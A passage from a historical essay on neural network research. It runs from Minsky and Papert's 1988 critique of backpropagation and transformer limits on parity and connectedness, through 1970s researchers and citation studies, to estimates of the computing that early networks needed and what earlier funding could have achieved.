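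The solution is less attractive for longer rows. With 40 inputs, it needs weights in a ratio of more than 500,000 to 1, reminiscent of the enormous weights in the 1969 theorems. Using two hidden units to compare each pair of opposite inputs would avoid such large weights, but the network would then need 40 hidden units instead of two.

The Dreyfus brothers discussed the hidden units of the family network, which had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt …" about 24 people in two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 true statements, and it then completed the other four correctly. One hidden unit separated the English people from the Italians, while most of the others did not depend on nationality, so what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. Four test cases are very few,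 but an elementary perceptron could not have developed these features because its association units are fixed.

The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the original perceptron, also helped pay for this work. Interest grew quickly. Olazaran cites a publication-based count by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, in which the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988.

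NETtalk was an early attraction, a network that learned to read English aloud. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 outputs and about 18,000 weights. After training on 1,024 words it was 95% accurate, and it scored 78% on further text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program built from rules, still pronounced English better, but it took years to develop, while NETtalk took a summer. By 1989 Neurogammon, a backgammon program trained with backpropagation, had beaten all its rivals at a computer games tournament in London.

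### Minsky and Papert's reply

Rumelhart and colleagues presented their results as an answer to *Perceptrons*, writing that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was "misplaced". Minsky and Papert defended their pessimism in a new prologue and epilogue when they reissued the book in 1988.

Minsky and Papert began with the method. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, they called backpropagation "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". Following a gradient was an old idea known as hill-climbing, which worked on easy problems and "almost always became impractical" on larger ones. Nobody had proved which problems the new version could solve, and unlike the perceptron rule, it could miss a solution that existed. The four-input parity network had needed 45,200 presentations. They wrote that nobody could know whether this was a good result or a bad one without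 understanding why it took so long.

Minsky and Papert were right that there was no theory and that success on 16 patterns proved little, but they were wrong about what would happen at larger sizes. The family network had 576 connections. The largest language models today have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and developers train them by gradient descent, using backpropagation to compute the gradient.

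In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues found bad local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that adding a few more connections opened paths around the barriers that create these minima. If so, a bigger network should often be easier to train than a small one, the opposite of what Minsky and Papert expected.

The method had to change to reach that size, however. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than ¼, so each extra layer multiplies the error signal by at most ¼ of a weight. If the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of more than a million over ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Designers later adopted units with a steeper slope, chose the starting weights more carefully, and added connections that carry signals past a layer. Until then, caution about scale looked reasonable. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword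 (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, recalls that neural network research "died again" after its second age and came back two decades later under the name deep learning.

Minsky and Papert's next objection concerned sampling. The symmetry network processed all 64 possible patterns before each change to its weights, so it followed the exact gradient. A retina as large as the Mark I's has too many possible patterns for that, so a trainer has to estimate the gradient from a sample. Minsky and Papert feared that the noise in the estimate would hide the signal.

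The number of examples needed to detect a signal depends on the task. The noise in an average over B examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, however many possible patterns there are, so a modest sample is enough if the signal is strong. Language evidently has many regularities that produce strong signals, because language models learn even though each update uses only a tiny fraction of the training text.

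But parity behaves as Minsky and Papert feared, and they singled it out in the epilogue. Suppose a trainer secretly chooses some of 30 inputs, and the correct answer is 1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are on. There are 2³⁰ possible choices, or about a billion, and any two give the same answer on exactly half of all patterns, so their answers are uncorrelated. The part of the gradient that depends on the correct answers is a correlation between those answers and some function of the inputs. If that function is scaled to an average square of 1, its squared correlations with the answers for all the possible choices add up to no more than 1, because those answers are uncorrelated with each other. A typical correlation is therefore at most about 1 in 33,000, and it takes around a billion examples to reduce the sampling noise to that level. The 1986 experiments used four inputs and included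 every pattern in each sweep, so they were too small to run into this difficulty.

Minsky and Papert also doubted that one large network of uniform design could account for intelligence. They thought the brain's powers came from many smaller networks, each specialised by evolution and connected to the others in particular ways, and expected that artificial systems would need a similar structure.

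The history of language models is evidence against this as a forecast about engineering. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of small pieces, using dozens of layers with the same design. The same network writes prose, translates, and produces computer programs, and nobody assigned parts of it to these jobs in advance. Many recent models divide some of their layers into sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each piece of text. But Minsky and Papert had in mind specialists with different designs, whereas these experts usually start out alike and become different through training, as parts of one large network that learns by one method.

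Minsky and Papert made a more modest version of the claim in 1969, and it has held up better. They wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". Image recognition provides an example. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and wired it so that the same small feature detectors operated at every position. Once the network had learned a feature in one place, it could detect it anywhere, which dealt with much of the trouble that the Mark I had when a letter was moved. The researchers had built in the assumption that position should matter less than shape, and backpropagation set the weights within that structure.

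### Parity and connectedness in transformers

The 1969 theorems about order do not cover transformers, which have many layers and can combine information from the whole input. But researchers still use parity and connectedness to study what transformers can do, and transformers still have difficulty with both, for related reasons.

In each layer of a transformer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. An average is insensitive to single items, and Hahn (2020) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, under certain assumptions, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For parity, every such change should reverse the answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022) nevertheless showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that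 suitable weights exist, by constructing a transformer by hand that computes parity at any length. It uses attention to find what fraction of the symbols are 1s, then works out from this whether their number is odd. Transformers therefore have the suitable weights for parity that Minsky and Papert proved perceptrons lack, but gradient descent still does not find them, as Minsky and Papert suspected but did not prove.

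Breaking the task into steps can make parity easier to learn. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2025) studied a one-layer transformer learning the parity of a hidden selection of inputs. They proved that gradient methods need a great many updates if the training data contain only the final answers. If the data also include intermediate results, each the exclusive-or of two earlier items, the transformer can learn the task in a single update, because each small step has a strong signal of its own. Language models do something similar when they write out their working. A model that keeps a running record of "odd so far" or "even so far" carries out the simple serial program that Minsky and Papert contrasted with the perceptron in 1969.

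A multilayer network with enough hidden units can compute any property of a retina of fixed size, including connectedness. Minsky and Papert's 1988 claim that multilayer networks would be "no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons" is therefore false if taken literally. Connectedness is still a harder problem because of how much the network must grow as the picture gets larger.

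*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) addresses this for graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot decide whether two points are connected in arbitrarily large graphs, if some widely believed but unproved conjectures about computation are true. It can if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size, because each round of computation can double the distance covered. Once the network has found which points lie within four steps of each other, it can join two such stretches to find those within eight. On a 100-by-100 grid no path needs more than 10,000 steps, so 14 doublings, which cover 16,384, are enough.

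This supports Minsky and Papert's suspicion that determining connectedness takes a series of steps, each building on the last. It also shows that the series can be short and that a deep network can carry it out. In 1988, they underestimated how much a few more layers would add.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through graphs, using a practically unlimited supply of examples. With suitable examples the networks learned the task, and their layers worked much as the theory suggests, each one enlarging the set of points known to be reachable. But learning became harder as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor training the networks to write out the search removed the problem. These networks were small and trained on only one task. A current language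 model with access to a computer can avoid the difficulty by writing a short program that traces the links one at a time.

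## Did neural-network research stop in the 1970s?

Researchers in at least six countries, most of them outside AI, published on neural networks during the 1970s, and some trained networks with several layers. Many people later thought that research in the whole field had stopped. In 1981 Minsky told a New Yorker interviewer, in a passage Olazaran quotes, that after *Perceptrons* "ten years went without another significant paper on the subject". He may have meant only further theorems about simple perceptrons, since he was explaining that he and Papert had used up the easy problems.

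### Who carried on

| Researchers | Where | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Grossberg | MIT, then Boston University | Equations for networks whose activity varies continuously; learning without a trainer |
| James Anderson | Brown University | Associative memory |
| Teuvo Kohonen | Helsinki University of Technology | Associative memory; networks that arrange their units into maps |
| Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw | Germany and Britain | How nerve connections form orderly maps |
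| Shun-ichi Amari | University of Tokyo | Mathematical theory of learning and memory in networks |
| Kunihiko Fukushima | NHK broadcasting laboratories, Tokyo | The neocognitron, a multilayer network for recognising shapes |
| Alexey Ivakhnenko | Institute of Cybernetics, Kyiv | Networks trained one layer at a time |

Grossberg started before the perceptron was famous. In an interview that Anderson and Rosenfeld (1998) published in *Talking Nets*, he dated his basic model to 1957–58, his first year as a student at Dartmouth College. Psychologists knew that people learn the middle of a list more slowly than its ends, and he wanted equations that would explain why. In the usual notation, the activity xᵢ of each unit changes according to

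rate of change of xᵢ = −Axᵢ + f(x₁)w₁ᵢ + f(x₂)w₂ᵢ + … + Iᵢ

The first term makes activity fade. The middle terms are signals from other units, each passed through a curve f and multiplied by a weight, and Iᵢ is input from outside. Activity serves as short-term memory and the slowly changing weights as long-term memory.

In 1984 the physicist John Hopfield published a network with equations of the same form, and people began calling it the Hopfield model. Grossberg said he had published at least fifty papers on the model by then. In 2024, after Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, Grossberg repeated the complaint and pointed to his articles of 1967 to 1972 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 1957 date rests on his memory, but anyone can check the articles, which appeared in one of America's best-known journals while he was teaching at MIT.

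Anderson and Kohonen separately published very similar models of memory in 1972. To store a pair of patterns, the network adds to each weight the product of the activities at its two ends, much as Hebb had proposed. After it has stored the pairs x₁ → y₁, x₂ → y₂ and so on, an input x produces

output = (x·x₁)y₁ + (x·x₂)y₂ + …

where x·x₁ measures how far x overlaps with x₁. If every stored input has length 1 and none overlaps with another, x₁ brings back exactly y₁. If they do overlap, the memories mix. All the pairs share the same weights, so there is no separate copy of any of them to look up, which is the kind of memory Rosenblatt had argued for in 1958. But the model has only one layer of weights, so it did not touch the problem that had defeated the two Stanford groups.

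Fukushima's neocognitron, which he described in English in 1980, has several layers that alternate between two kinds of cell. Each cell of the first kind detects a small feature, such as a corner, and the network has copies of each detector at every position. A cell of the second kind takes input from copies of one detector across a small area and responds if any of them is active, so a corner can move a little without changing that cell's response. Later layers combine these responses into larger features and allow further movement, until the cells in the last layer respond to a whole figure almost wherever it appears.

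Fukushima's neocognitron learned its features without being given the correct answers. When a pattern appeared, the network strengthened the connections of the cells that responded most strongly and made the same changes to their copies at other positions. Fukushima tested it on only a handful of digits, but it directly addressed the Mark I's difficulty with letters that had moved. LeCun's postcode reader later combined a similar design with backpropagation.

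### Training one layer at a time

Ivakhnenko went further with training. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces his method to 1965 and calls the resulting networks perhaps the first deep learning systems of their type. The fullest early account in English is by Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*. Each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and calculates

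y = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄v² + a₅uv

The network grows as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a testing set.
2. Make a unit for every pair of inputs. Choose its six coefficients so that its output comes as close as possible to the correct final answer over the training set.
3. Measure each unit's error on the testing set and keep only the best units.
4. Use the outputs of these units as the inputs to a new layer, and repeat.
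5. Stop when the error on the testing set no longer falls.

Ivakhnenko trained every hidden unit to predict the final answer, which avoided the old problem of deciding what a hidden unit should have done. Each unit's coefficients can then be found by solving six linear equations, with no search. Each layer starts from the best predictions of the previous layer and improves on them. Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, in which a grower sows many seeds, crosses the best plants and repeats the process for several generations, but spoils the stock by continuing too long.

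His worked example was the British economy from 1954 to 1968. He wanted to predict an index based on income from employment and gross trading surplus, using 14 inputs. These form 91 pairs, so he fitted 91 units in each layer and kept 14. The testing error was lowest at the sixth layer, at 2.71%. Since each layer squares the outputs of the last, the full formula by then was a polynomial of degree 64.

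This was less impressive as forecasting than it sounds. Ivakhnenko had 13 usable data points, and he trained on ten and tested on the three that varied least. Each layer had 91 candidate units, so some were bound to fit three points by luck. The network's prediction for 1969 was 0.698, and the true figure was 0.691. The simple trend line he had fitted beforehand gave 0.686, which was slightly closer.

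One of Ivakhnenko's units can compute exclusive-or exactly, as u + v − 2uv, but his method can't learn the parity of three inputs when all eight patterns are equally common. Each first-layer unit receives only two of the inputs, and whatever their values, odd and even parity are equally likely. The best fit for every unit in that layer is therefore a constant ½, so the second layer receives no information about the inputs. Backpropagation can train early units to be useful to later ones even when their outputs alone don't predict the answer.

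Still, this was a working procedure for training a six-layer network, which Ivakhnenko called a perceptron. The work also reached American readers. A member of the American firm Adaptronics met him in the Soviet Union in 1968 and invited him to write for an American engineering journal. The article came out in October 1971, three months after Rosenblatt's death.

### Backpropagation before 1986

The mathematics of backpropagation was also available. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a French history of the two approaches, lists versions by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985.

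A computer rounds the result of each step in a long calculation, and Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, wanted to know how much each rounding changes the final answer. If a program adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by 4, an error in the sum makes the answer wrong by four times as much. His method worked backward from the answer and found this multiplying factor for every step in a single pass. Backpropagation uses the same factors to adjust a network's weights, but his thesis was in Finnish and was not about networks.

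Werbos worked out a similar backward calculation in a Harvard doctoral thesis on forecasting in the social sciences, where he wanted to fit models with many adjustable numbers. In the early 1980s, he published a description of the calculation's use in neural networks. Control engineers had been using related calculations since about 1960, for instance to find the best path for a rocket. One of them, Stuart Dreyfus, published a derivation based on the chain rule in 1962, long before he and his brother wrote about the fate of perceptrons.

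These early versions of backpropagation show that the missing calculation was not especially hard to find, and that the people who found it were mostly working on something else. Neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos published an experiment with a neural network in the 1970s, so their work is not evidence that anyone was training networks by backpropagation at the time.

### Networks under other names

Some perceptron research continued under a different label. Duda and Hart, who had worked on Minos at SRI, published the textbook *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* in 1973. It taught the perceptron rule and Widrow's least mean squares rule as statistical methods for dividing data into classes, so a student could learn both without thinking about neurons.

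Widrow's rule also remained in use in adaptive filters. In 1975 his group described how to remove noise from a signal using a second sensor that picks up mainly the noise. The filter learns how the second recording relates to the noise in the first, then estimates that noise and subtracts it. One use was to separate a fetus's heartbeat from its mother's.

These fields preserved the methods that already worked, which trained a single layer of weights. Engineers did not need hidden units to cancel echoes, so the unsolved problem of how to train them got little attention. Researchers who moved into neuroscience and psychology remained interested in larger networks, but they wanted to explain brains and behaviour, so a model of memory could succeed without recognising letters any better than the Mark I had.

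Neural-network researchers also lost touch with one another. Rumelhart told Olazaran that the people working on networks in the 1970s were "pretty much in isolation", and Anderson recalled that "people were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". Both men were explaining why they later helped organise the field, so they had some reason to stress how scattered it had been. But the repeated discoveries of backpropagation and the two memory models of 1972 support their accounts.

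### Counting citations

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières tried to measure the standing of the two approaches. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large index of academic publications, for terms typical of each, and found 106,278 connectionist publications and 65,522 symbolic ones. They then counted the publications that each group cited and plotted the ratio of the two counts from 1935 to 2005.

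Symbolic AI was ahead of neural-network research throughout 1965–1985. Cardon and colleagues date the start of its lead to the early 1960s in one passage and the mid-1960s in another, and its end to the early 1990s. Both starting dates are several years before *Perceptrons*, which is consistent with the evidence that the American groups were already leaving the field by 1966.

The curve begins in 1935, though, long before anyone wrote about perceptrons or expert systems, so its dates appear to be those of the cited works, not the publications citing them. If so, a paper from 1975 counts because someone cited it later, perhaps decades later. The curve then measures which older work later researchers found useful, and only indirectly how much research was done in 1975.

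Research can have little standing in its own time and still be influential later, as happened with neural networks from the mid-1990s. Cardon and colleagues find connectionism clearly dominant from then on, but they also report that from 1995 to 2007 network researchers had very little institutional support and conferences rejected their papers. The same could have happened in the 1970s.

The ratio of cited network papers to cited symbolic papers can also fall while both numbers grow. If network papers rose from 100 to 150 and symbolic papers from 100 to 600, the ratio would drop from 1 to ¼, even though network research had grown by half. Cardon and colleagues also plot the two totals separately, which avoids this problem but still leaves out work that nobody in their two groups cited.

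The choice of search terms also affects the results. Cardon and colleagues' connectionist list includes "perceptron", "backprop" and "artificial neural network", but not "connectionist", "associative memory", "pattern recognition" or "adaptive filter". Kohonen's papers still count when a later article on perceptrons cites them, but the influence of Widrow's rule on telephone engineers hardly shows up. The symbolic list includes "minimax", which is also a common term in statistics and game theory, so the search may have picked up articles unrelated to AI.

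The index also misses some citations because of their language or form of publication. A thesis or technical report can count if an indexed article cites it. But Soviet engineers who cited Ivakhnenko in Russian, or Japanese engineers who cited Amari in Japanese, would mostly have published in journals that the index covered poorly or not at all.

Other studies add only a little evidence. Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, estimate that perhaps no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s, and several thousand by the end of the 1980s. The early figure is a historical judgement rather than a count. Their count for 1986 was about 200, so if the two figures are comparable, the field had not grown in between.

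They also sent questionnaires to researchers who had published on networks in 1988 and 1989, and 720 replied. They classed a quarter of the respondents as pioneers, people who had entered the field before it was widely accepted. The academics among the pioneers reported caring more about intellectual interest, and less about funding, than later entrants did. Nearly 70% had begun as students. This fits a field with little money, but the survey missed anyone who had left the field by 1988.

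McCain, in *Explorations in Bibliometric Historiography*, writes that neural networks "emerged from exile" in the early 1980s, but her data start in 1980, so they cover the return but not the years before it. She grouped papers often cited together and found that the number of groups on neural networks grew eightfold between 1989 and 1990. Van Raan and Tijssen (1993), in *Neural Network Research*, write that researchers studied many network models of memory and pattern recognition in the 1970s, though this claim comes from their historical introduction, not their mapping.

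*How popular are neural networks over the years?* (2021) is the only direct count of publications by year, but it comes from a personal website and is a weak source. It shows Google Scholar entries for "neural networks" rising steadily through the 1960s and 1970s. The search would include papers on real nerve cells, and scientific publishing as a whole was growing, so the rise doesn't show that work on artificial networks was flourishing. It is, however, evidence against the idea that the subject disappeared.

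### The decline was steepest in American AI

Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of neural-network researchers for the 1970s, but the evidence about where they worked is fairly clear. Olazaran judges that activity fell to its "minimum levels" after 1969, but declined much less in Europe than in the United States. He lists twelve researchers who continued, and says the list is incomplete. Five worked in the United States, five in Europe and two in Japan, whereas the three main perceptron groups of the early 1960s had all been American. The list leaves out Soviet work, including Ivakhnenko's.

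The answer depends heavily on the country. In Britain, Lighthill's review treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas and gave them as much attention as symbolic AI. A reviewer of American AI at the time would have had little reason to do so.

American AI researchers had stopped treating neural networks as a serious option. David Marr, a British scientist who between 1969 and 1971 published influential theories of how networks of neurons in the brain learn, later moved to machine vision at MIT. He came to think that the task of seeing had to be understood separately from the machinery that carries it out, and wrote that explanations in terms of neurons were now "gone", except as a way of implementing a method. Marr gave a scientific reason for the change, and there is no need to suppose that anyone pushed him, but the field lost one of the decade's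 most talented network theorists.

The isolation began to end in June 1979, when Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting at La Jolla, California, for people who had worked on similar problems without knowing each other's research. A group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981. Its members called their subject "parallel distributed processing", a name that, according to Cardon and colleagues, the group chose to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism". Rumelhart, one of its leaders, came from symbolic research. He turned to networks because he had difficulty getting schemas to work, which are data structures much like Minsky's frames.

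## Would neural networks have succeeded sooner without the collapse?

Neural networks would probably have become useful some years sooner, but the price of computing would still have limited their progress. This assumes that ARPA had supported networks as generously as symbolic AI from 1965 to 1985, and that computers had become faster and cheaper exactly as they did. Multilayer networks began doing routine commercial work, such as reading cheques, in the 1990s, and they became the leading approach to AI after 2012. Either date could have come earlier, but only with a training method, enough computing power and enough examples.

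### Was the training method hard to find?

The step that the two Stanford groups failed to find looks small in hindsight, since several people found it while working on other problems. Widrow was already close, because his LMS rule followed the slope of an error for a single unit. Anyone with the right mathematics and a reason to look could probably have found the method.

However, Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson did have a reason to look, and they searched for several years with military funding but failed. Their equipment was probably one obstacle. They built machines from threshold units, which kept the circuits simple but ruled out backpropagation. SRI's group could have simulated smooth units once it had a computer, but it got one only nineteen months before the Army contract ended.

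After 1966 few computer scientists were studying neural networks. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the major AI textbooks of the late 1970s and 1980s dealt only with symbolic methods. Elaine Rich gave networks two sentences in her 1983 textbook, writing that no attempt to start from a random network had "met with any degree of success". With more people and easier access to computers, someone would probably have trained a multilayer network by backpropagation in the early 1970s.

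Researchers would still have had more work to do. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of a history of military computing research, gives Hinton's explanation of why networks disappointed in the 1980s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some details wrong, such as the starting weights and the shape of each unit's response. They could have corrected these details earlier. Fukushima's networks of the 1970s already used units whose response does not flatten out for large inputs, a feature that later helped people train deep networks. But researchers find out which details matter by training and comparing many networks, which takes computer time.

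### The cost of a backgammon network

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, is a convenient test case because it needed no collected data. As Tesauro (1992) explains in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, it learned by playing against itself. The network takes a position as input and estimates each side's chance of winning. The program scores every legal move and plays the one it scores highest. After each turn, it adjusts the network's weights to move its earlier estimates slightly towards the latest one, and at the end of the game, towards the actual result.

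Epoch AI, a research organisation that records how much computing AI systems need, puts the training at 1.8×10¹³ arithmetic operations. The published details allow a rough check:

1. The network had 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and 4 outputs, so it had about 8,100 weights and constants. Scoring a position takes one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or about 16,000 operations.
2. A roll of the dice allows about 20 legal moves on average, according to Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*. Choosing a move therefore takes about 320,000 operations.
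3. Games between people last 50 to 60 turns. The 200,000 training games would then contain about 11 million turns, which needed 3.5×10¹² operations.
4. Adjusting the weights adds roughly half as much again, for a total of about 5×10¹².

This estimate is less than a third of Epoch's figure of 1.8×10¹³ operations, but it is probably too low, because the network played almost at random early in training, and such games can last hundreds or thousands of turns. The training took two weeks on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, so Epoch's figure would mean a continuous 15 million operations a second, which is fast but possible for such a machine. The true number probably lies between the two estimates. At a million operations a second, 5×10¹² operations would take 58 days, and Epoch's figure, rounded up to 2×10¹³, would take about 230 days.

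### A smaller network for reading digits

LeCun's postcode reader needed much less computing. Epoch lists it at 1.5×10¹² operations, but that seems too high. The 1989 network had 64,660 connections and trained on 7,291 images, which it went through 23 times. Each connection takes about two operations on the way forward and four on the way back, so the total is

64,660 × 6 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.5×10¹⁰

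Epoch AI's figure is 23 times larger, so Epoch may have counted the passes twice. It warns that its figures can be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the entry. The lower count also fits better with the three days of training on a Sun workstation, because Epoch's figure would require nearly six million operations a second, which the machine could not have sustained.

### On the machines of the time

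Training a network, like solving a large system of linear equations, is mostly multiplying and adding. Dongarra (1993) compared about a hundred computers on solving such systems in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, and results from this test give realistic speeds for machines of the 1970s. For the older IBM 7090, *ARPA and SCI* gives a range of 50,000 to 100,000 operations a second, and the table uses the midpoint.

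| Machine | Introduced | Operations per second | Backgammon network | Postcode network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 75,000 | 2 to 8 years | 10 days |
| IBM 370/158 | 1972 | 230,000 | 8 months to 2½ years | 3 days |
| IBM 370/168 | 1972 | 1.2 million | 7 weeks to 6 months | 15 hours |
| DEC VAX-11/780 | 1977 | 140,000 | 1 to 4 years | 5 days |

These times hold only if the machine runs nothing else, day and night, and the first attempt works. Tesauro trained networks of several sizes and tried various settings, so the whole project took several times as long as the final run.

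The machines were also expensive. A month's rent on a 7090 was about $63,500, more than Rosenblatt could expect from ONR in a year. A 370/168 cost millions of dollars. The VAX was slower, but a university department could afford its price of well over $100,000. A well-funded group could therefore have trained the postcode network by the early 1970s, and a department with a VAX could have done so by the end of the decade. The backgammon network would have taken up a large part of a national laboratory's computer.

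The laboratory would have gained little for its money. Tesauro's self-taught network won 66.2% of its games against a commercial program that human experts beat about 75% of the time. The network was about as good as Neurogammon, his earlier network, which had learned from expert play. Hans Berliner had already written BKG, a backgammon program, by hand in the 1970s, and it won a short match against the world champion in 1979. Tesauro rated BKG slightly stronger than the self-taught network. The later versions of TD-Gammon that nearly equalled the best human players also used hand-designed inputs and, by the second version, much longer training and a search through possible replies.

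Special circuits might have been cheaper than a general-purpose computer. SRI's Minos had 6,600 weights working at the same time, and a machine that adjusted 6,600 weights 1,000 times a second would have been faster than a 370/168. But backpropagation needs accurate multiplication at every connection, which Minos did not provide. Engineers would also have had to choose the network's design before building the machine, when nobody yet knew which designs worked.

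Running a trained network also costs money. The postcode network takes about 130,000 operations to read one digit, so a 370/168 would have read fewer than two five-digit codes a second, about the pace of two clerks at a sorting machine. A working network might have impressed funders in 1973, but no post office would have bought one until computing became much cheaper.

### What could a network have learned from?

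Labelled collections existed before 1985, but they were small. The SRI group trained Minos on 75 slides. In the early 1960s W. H. Highleyman of Bell Laboratories collected 1,800 hand-printed letters and digits from 50 people, and other groups tested their programs on this collection. LeCun's network used about four times as many images, all of them digits. Collecting that many in 1970 would have been tedious but not difficult. The mail supplied plenty of examples, and a clerk who labelled one every ten seconds would have finished in about 20 hours.

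Machine-readable text was harder to get. The Brown Corpus, compiled at Brown University in the 1960s, contained about a million words of American English. Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that IBM's speech researchers found 100 million words inside their own company, in legal documents IBM had typed into its computers while defending itself against antitrust actions.

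A large text collection would not have been enough without faster machines. Epoch lists a neural language model from 2003 that trained on the Brown Corpus and needed 1.3×10¹⁴ operations, which would have occupied a 370/168 for more than three years. Training on photographs took far more computation. AlexNet, the network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures from the internet. It needed 4.7×10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, over 90 years at its theoretical top speed.

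### The cases for a long delay and for almost none

One argument that the collapse delayed neural networks starts with the postcode network. The mathematics was available by the 1960s, and a 1972 computer could have trained the network in less than a day. If research had continued, the field would have had about fifteen more years to find good starting weights and designs, and would have been ready to use each faster computer as it arrived.

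More funding could also have sped up progress somewhat. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that the computing used for notable learning systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement in chips. At that rate, a group with ten times the budget could do what others could afford five and a half years later, and a group with a hundred times the budget would be eleven years ahead. ARPA could offer roughly ten times as much as ONR, or more, which was equivalent to at least about five years of hardware progress.

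The argument that the collapse caused almost no delay is that more money could not have produced technology that nobody could yet build. *ARPA and SCI* makes this argument about the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US military's research agency spent about a billion dollars from 1983 to 1993. Expert systems of the time ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules a second, and the planners wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second. The fast computers arrived, but the expert systems did not work at that size. Neural networks had the opposite problem, because they would improve with more computing but no computer was powerful enough to show it. The review concludes that nobody could have achieved the results of modern deep learning in the 1980s or early 1990s.

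The largest neural networks did have to wait for more powerful computers. But researchers trained a network to read postcodes in 1989, and they could have done so on an earlier computer.

### The slow years from 1986 to 2012

The period after 1986 is a partial test, because by then backpropagation was well known and funding had returned. Progress was still slow. The US Postal Service supplied Bell Labs with digits from the mid-1980s, and the laboratory designed special chips for networks, but its digit reader did not go into commercial cheque-reading machines until 1996. According to Haigh, networks remained marginal until the 2010s despite a burst of interest in the mid-1990s.

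IBM's speech research is a good comparison for the earlier period. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group stopped writing rules for language and began estimating from data how likely one word was to follow another. The group did not use neural networks, but it had the rich sponsor, mainframes and large body of data (100 million words) that they also needed. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Ordinary buyers could not get usable dictation on a personal computer until the end of the 1990s. So even a well-supported project that learned from data had to wait many years for cheap hardware.

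But hardware cannot explain the whole wait until 2012, because some of the gains had been available for several years before anyone pursued them. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers proposed training on graphics chips in 2005 and were training image networks on them by 2006. In 2007 Google built two statistical language models that, by Epoch's estimates, each used more computing than AlexNet would five years later. In speech recognition, Hinton and two graduate students began a project at Microsoft in 2009 and within months matched a system the company had been developing for over a decade.

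The test is only partial because the field of 1986 was a product of the collapse. It was small, and most computer scientists had learned nothing about networks as students. Its support also didn't last beyond the mid-1990s. A larger field in 1986 and steadier support afterwards might have shortened the slow years, though the computing power available would still have limited by how much.

### Did AI as a whole slow down?

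Many histories call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest disappeared, and they usually blame Lighthill's 1973 report. Lighthill supported industrial automation and computer models of the nervous system on their own merits, but thought that work on robots and general intelligence had failed to connect them. So he was not criticising neural networks. Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing funding from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the leading British centre for AI.

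Haigh also doubts that the Lighthill report caused a collapse elsewhere. It appeared just as Congress was restricting military research for unrelated reasons, and interest in AI kept growing. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest better than progress or money, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories that depended on large military contracts may have suffered. Still, a field that nearly triples its membership in five years is not in general decline. Haigh dates the real AI winter from the late 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on expert systems and been disappointed.

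By then symbolic AI had produced some useful systems. Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and Mycin diagnosed blood infections. XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned customers' orders for DEC's VAX computers into complete configurations. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, although by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. DART, a planning program from the Strategic Computing Initiative, helped organise supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. According to the history reviewed in *ARPA and SCI*, DART saved more than the whole initiative had cost.

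No neural network of the 1970s or 1980s could have configured a computer or planned a military supply operation. If ARPA had split its money equally between symbolic AI and neural networks in 1970, AI would probably have produced fewer useful products over the next fifteen years. Neglecting networks did more harm in the 1980s, when workstations became fast enough to train small ones and governments were spending heavily on expert systems.

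### A reasonable range

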